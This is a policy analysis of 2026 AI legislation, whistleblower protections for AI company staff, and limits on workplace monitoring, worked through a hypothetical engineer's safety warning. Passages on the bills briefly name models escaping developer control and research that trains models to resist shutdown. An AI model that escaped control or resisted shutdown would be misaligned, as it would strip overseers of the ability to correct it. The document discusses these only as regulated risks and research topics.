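Several American proposals from 2026 would let outsiders inspect AI companies more closely. Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its most advanced models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), citing Politico. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

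The government could then block a model's release or use, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would open assessed models to outside scrutiny more than individual experiments. Researchers could still try risky ideas and fail without an outsider watching, but a danger that arose between assessments might go unnoticed.

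The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports. A resident evaluator could see unfinished work and hear doubts that never reach a formal assessment. This could give worried staff someone to talk to, but it could also make them more careful about what they write, particularly if the evaluator's notes could be used in a lawsuit against their employer.

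An evaluator's presence does not forbid any experiment, so safety research needs no exemption from it. But the draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so safety researchers who need to study a stronger model might need permission to train one. Congress could reduce the chilling effect by giving evaluators access to experiment logs but barring them from naming individual researchers except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing.

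### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would forbid some research outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers systems easily modified to reach that level, and any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

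The summary lists no exemption for safety research. Running tests like those of Lynch and colleagues on an existing model might remain legal, since a test does not develop a new system. It is less clear whether researchers could deliberately train a model to resist being shut down in order to learn how to detect this behaviour. The new agency would supervise the removal of this kind of capability, and it might either welcome the research or treat the model as illegal.

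The breadth of the definition makes this uncertainty worse. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Schauer's reasoning about vague rules applies especially strongly here. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected week in prison, and many researchers would choose a safer subject.

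Supporters can answer that the penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and that losing some useful experiments is acceptable if superintelligence is a black ball. A ban might also need less surveillance than Bostrom's easy bomb would. As long as the most capable models require large data centres, inspectors can look for those instead of reading every researcher's messages. That advantage would shrink if training became much cheaper. Licensing specified safety experiments in advance, and having the agency supervise them, would preserve much of the research without weakening the ban on everything else.

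## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers and limits on workplace monitoring

An engineer at an AI company finds that a new model will help people break into hospital computer systems if they word their requests cleverly. The engineer estimates that one such attack could kill or seriously injure 20 people and cause $200 million in damage. Managers think the danger is exaggerated and release the model. The engineer wants to warn the government but cannot name any law the company has broken.

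In much of the United States, the company could probably dismiss the engineer for the warning. No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, although Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing. According to the Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most of those companies have their headquarters in the state. It covers employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

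Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, people have been immune from lawsuits and prosecution if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer does not suspect a violation, so handing over the test results could be risky even where the company is not allowed to fire anyone for it.

### California's catastrophic-risk threshold

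California tried to close the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who warns that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to show that it is illegal.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

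The engineer's warning meets neither requirement. Twenty casualties and $200 million are below the threshold, and the hackers would be directing the model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law excludes human-directed attacks no matter how large.

The engineer may not be a covered employee either. The term means someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to a loss. LawAI thinks a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

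The law also applies only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI counted two companies publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI.

The engineer might do better to report that the company broke a promise. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially misleading statements about those risks. Any employee may report a violation of these duties under the older general statute. If the company's framework promised a test of the model's hacking abilities and the company skipped it, the engineer could report the missing test without estimating casualties. But the engineer has less to report, and so less protection, if the framework is vague or promises little.

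SB 53's remedies are stronger than its definitions. Once employees show that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help employees in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company gives another reason for the dismissal. Employees can also ask a judge to block the retaliation during the case, and the judge must consider "the chilling effect on other covered employees". The Supreme Court, by contrast, did not count such an effect as an injury in its surveillance cases.

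The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the threat of a lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent.

### Europe and New York

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives or colleagues who might suffer because of a report. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, and a danger alone does not qualify. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. The engineer could argue that releasing the model with weak safeguards breached the Act. Even if that turned out to be wrong, the directive would still protect the engineer as long as the belief was reasonable.

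The directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, launched a secure reporting tool, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. The directive requires companies and authorities to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent, a protection SB 53 does not explicitly offer. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the AI Office's tool, but would find it hard to challenge a dismissal in California under European law.

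The original version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that the governor signed in December 2025, barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that section. The rest of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Even so, the engineer would probably be safer in New York than in California. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. The engineer would normally have to try to alert the employer before going to a public body. Illinois has a similar standard for employees.

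### Three proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend this kind of protection nationwide. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) applies the bill to a case much like the engineer's, in which a company ignores its own evaluators and releases a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company would be breaking the law. The bill would protect the evaluators anyway if they reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover warnings, like the one Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board, that weak security might let outsiders steal a model.

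Employees could not sign these rights away in a confidentiality agreement. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with lost pay and damages, according to Grassley's statement on Capitol Releases. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover highly speculative fears either. They defend limiting who can receive disclosures because a broader law could let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to a competitor.

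In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger because it also covers contractors. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only a committee. The amendment therefore still needed the full Senate's approval or a place in the final compromise.

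The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released for comment in June, would give the engineer less protection. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, and entitle them to twice their lost pay. The summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, in July. That bill had not become law as of early December.

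The draft could even leave some Californians worse off. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target AI model development, but not laws that apply to everyone. It might therefore remove SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks, but it would leave New York's general law in place.

| Rule | Who is covered | The engineer's warning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
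| California's SB 53 | Safety staff for catastrophic risks, all employees for violations | Probably unprotected | In force since January 2026 |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff | Protected if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Probably protected | In force |
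| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees | Probably protected | Bill before Congress |
| Amendment to the defence bill | Employees and contractors | Probably protected | Submitted in June 2026, with no full Senate vote on the defence bill by mid-October |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors | Probably unprotected | Discussion draft |

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

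In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what people risk when they report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each one for up to three hours. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The percentages in the table are ranges because the sources were sometimes inconclusive.

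| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Someone retaliated against the whistleblower | 57–67% |
| The whistleblower unjustly lost their job | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

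Famous whistleblowing cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Retaliation makes a better story, so it may be less common among lesser-known whistleblowers, and anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The sample also includes only people who reported successfully, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet out of fear. The finding that whistleblowers tend to report internally before going outside is more credible, because Beri and Baker cite other research that found the same pattern. This suggests that companies usually get a chance to fix a problem before an outsider hears about it.

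At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report. A well-staffed office might reduce that doubt, which a ban on retaliation does not address. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift them, or about 500 to 830 tips each.

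Beri and Baker also recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, just as the commission pays its whistleblowers 10 to 30%. SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million, so a 30% share of one would be at most $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The engineer would receive nothing, because the engineer's company has broken no law and would pay no penalty.

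### Company policies and what staff think of them

Most people who see a problem will encounter their employer's own rules before any of these laws. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer criticises it as too general and notes that reports go through the company's legal department, which would also have to defend the company against the whistleblower. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a policy.

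*AI Companies*, a comparison of six companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, lists only OpenAI as having a public whistleblowing policy. The comparison is undated and may predate Anthropic's publication of its own policy. It also finds that none of the six publishes results, such as the number of reports or the share of whistleblowers who later left. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a policy works.

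Many reports would not necessarily be a bad sign. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines. This fits Edmondson's finding that better hospital units recorded more errors, though well-run companies may simply both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

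AIWI's interviews with current and former staff of frontier AI companies suggest that many do not know or trust their employer's whistleblowing system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. The interviews do not show how common these fears are.

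A larger survey of employees at six AI companies, by AIWI and Coventry University, could help. It covers employees' concerns and what stops them from raising those concerns, and it was still collecting answers in June 2026. People with a grievance are probably more likely to respond, so its percentages may not represent all employees at these companies. Comparisons within the sample could still be useful, for instance between people who know their company's policy and people who do not.

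AIWI tells anyone taking its survey on a work device to switch to a personal one. It promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says that, to catch impostors, it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. Both precautions make sense, but a nervous employee who notices the contradiction may close the page.

### Bans on retaliation come too late

A ban on retaliation helps only after an employer has identified and punished someone. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors of the reports every quarter. But LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent a report. If only safety staff may use the channel, there are few suspects. Software like OpenAI's reported leak search could shorten the list further by checking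 who had opened the documents mentioned in the report.

In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security team to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. The team failed, but British regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018, and New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million. The same department will oversee New York's RAISE Act, which contains no rule against unmasking whistleblowers.

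Monitoring also makes it easier to find an excuse for dismissal. Suppose almost everyone at a company breaks a minor confidentiality rule once a year. If managers search five years of messages from only the one engineer who has complained, they will probably find several violations. Each may be real, but the company would never have looked for them without the complaint. Under SB 53, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, which should be difficult if a record shows that the search began the day after the complaint. Without that record, the engineer may never learn that the search took place.

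Some retaliation is too minor to take to court. A manager who suspects an engineer of whistleblowing can assign duller projects or recommend a smaller bonus, and the engineer would struggle to prove the motive. The surest protection is to keep the manager from learning who made the report, which requires limits on workplace monitoring.

### Limits on monitoring in American law

The main federal limit on workplace monitoring is the National Labor Relations Act, which bars employers from spying on employees who are organising to improve their working conditions, or making them think they are being spied on. Meta would probably have broken this rule if it had searched its recordings for people who discussed the petition. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would tend to discourage organising, but an acting successor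 withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

The act gives the engineer little help. It protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, and a lone warning about hospital computers is neither collective nor about the engineer's job. The act also excludes supervisors, who often have the best view of safety problems. The board can order a company to reinstate someone with back pay, but it cannot impose a fine.

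American employers may generally read messages on their own systems, especially if they have told staff they might. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring when an employee is hired, with penalties starting at $500. Notice may make monitoring feel fairer, since better-informed employees were more satisfied in the studies that Ravid and colleagues pooled. But giving notice does not limit what a company can search for.

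From January 2027, California will require companies that use software to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to promote or dismiss, to tell them beforehand and explain how the software works. These rules apply only where the software replaces human judgement or comes close to it. A leak search that gives an investigator a list of names would probably fall outside them, even if the investigator trusts the list too much. Separate Californian rules require companies to assess the risks of some kinds of employee profiling, by the end of 2027 if the profiling is already under way. Colorado's much-delayed rules on automated decisions, also due in 2027, likewise concern outcomes such as hiring more than the reading of messages.

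### Limits on monitoring in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring employees, must collect no more data than necessary, and may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. An employee's consent seldom counts as a legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is more than 2,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliation.

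Regulators have used these powers. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and had used them in employment decisions. The practice became known after a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for several hours, much as Meta's recordings became accessible in 2026.

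Employers in Europe can still investigate a leak, but they have to justify how they do it. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private chat messages and then dismissed him. The court held that Romanian judges should have examined whether Bărbulescu knew how far the monitoring went and whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. On that reasoning, checking who opened a leaked file is easier to defend than having AI read the messages of everyone who opened it.

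The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work gives dissent only limited protection. Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines count typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of a text. The ban therefore covers inferring anger from keystroke timing but not searching for angry messages, though data protection law still applies to such searches.

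### Four safeguards

A company could limit workplace monitoring more strictly than the law requires. No published trial has compared such limits at an AI company, so the evidence comes mainly from airlines, laboratory experiments and the failures of other employers.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Good in aviation, modest in experiments | Low | Small, if the rule has an exception for theft and sabotage |
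| Independent approval and logging of searches | Good in aviation, untested for messages | Moderate | Some delay |
| Deletion | No direct test of its effect on behaviour | Low, but old records are lost | Harms investigations that start late |
| Channels outside company systems | Good in aviation | Moderate, mostly for staff to read reports | Small, if recipients keep reports confidential |

#### Purpose limitation

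In experiments, promising to use monitoring data only for feedback had modest benefits. Pilots have accepted flight recordings under a similar rule, but their rule is backed by a union agreement and a gatekeeper.

The wording of the exceptions matters most. A company that allows its security team to use training data against "any policy violation" has promised very little, because an unauthorised conversation with a regulator may violate a policy. An exception limited to suspected theft of model weights, sabotage, violence or harassment would preserve most of the security benefit. The company would still lose some uses of the data, such as discovering that an employee does no work.

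#### Approved and logged searches

The security team could be required to send a written request to a reviewer, chosen jointly by staff and managers, before reading anyone's messages. The request would name the suspected offence, the people and the dates. The reviewer could approve a search for someone who copied model weights but refuse a search for the source of an article about a skipped safety test. If access logs left 40 equally likely suspects, the reviewer could also refuse to let the team read all 40 people's messages to find one person.

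If a company made 50 requests a year and each took an outside lawyer four hours at $500 an hour, the reviews would cost $100,000. That is 0.02% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. Delay is a more serious problem, since a thief can copy a file in minutes. The company could let its security team act immediately in an emergency and have the reviewer examine the search the next day. Software that blocks unusually large transfers would not need approval, because it does not read people's opinions.

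A reviewer who approves every request would not protect staff. Publishing the number of requests, refusals and people searched would help staff judge whether the reviewer is independent. The log should also record the exact instruction given to any AI model, since a request to find a stolen file can easily grow into a request to list everyone who has complained about the project. If the company later dismissed the engineer, a court could use the log to see whether managers had been looking for a reason to do so.

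#### Deletion

If the company with 5,000 staff from the earlier example keeps messages for five years, an investigator can search about 625 million of them. Deleting messages after 30 days reduces that to about 10 million.

But some problems come to light late. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and a 30-day limit on keeping its agents' logs could have destroyed the evidence. Deletion can also hurt whistleblowers, who may need an old message to prove they warned their manager. A sensible compromise would be to delete casual chat quickly but keep the logs of AI agents, safety test results and formal warnings for years. Companies must also preserve records relevant to a lawsuit, and should be especially careful not to delete a complaint just after receiving it.

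#### Channels outside company systems

People who report to NASA do not have to trust their airline, which is one reason NASA receives so many reports. Staff at AI companies can already use a personal phone to contact a lawyer, California's whistleblower hotline or the AI Office's reporting tool. This keeps the report off the company's systems but does not hide what the person looked at beforehand. If an engineer opens a test result, prints it and calls a regulator that evening, the access log may still identify them.

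A reporting channel should therefore accept a description without documents. An official who learns which test to ask for can request the results from the company, so worried staff don't have to copy confidential files to be believed, which is also better for security. The official should ask for a broad set of tests, because a request for a single obscure file would reveal who made the report.

This works only if the official has the power to ask and the expertise to understand the answer. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. California also does not guarantee confidentiality to people who report to either office. The engineer could call the state's hotline about the hospital-hacking model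 today, but the state might be unable to act.
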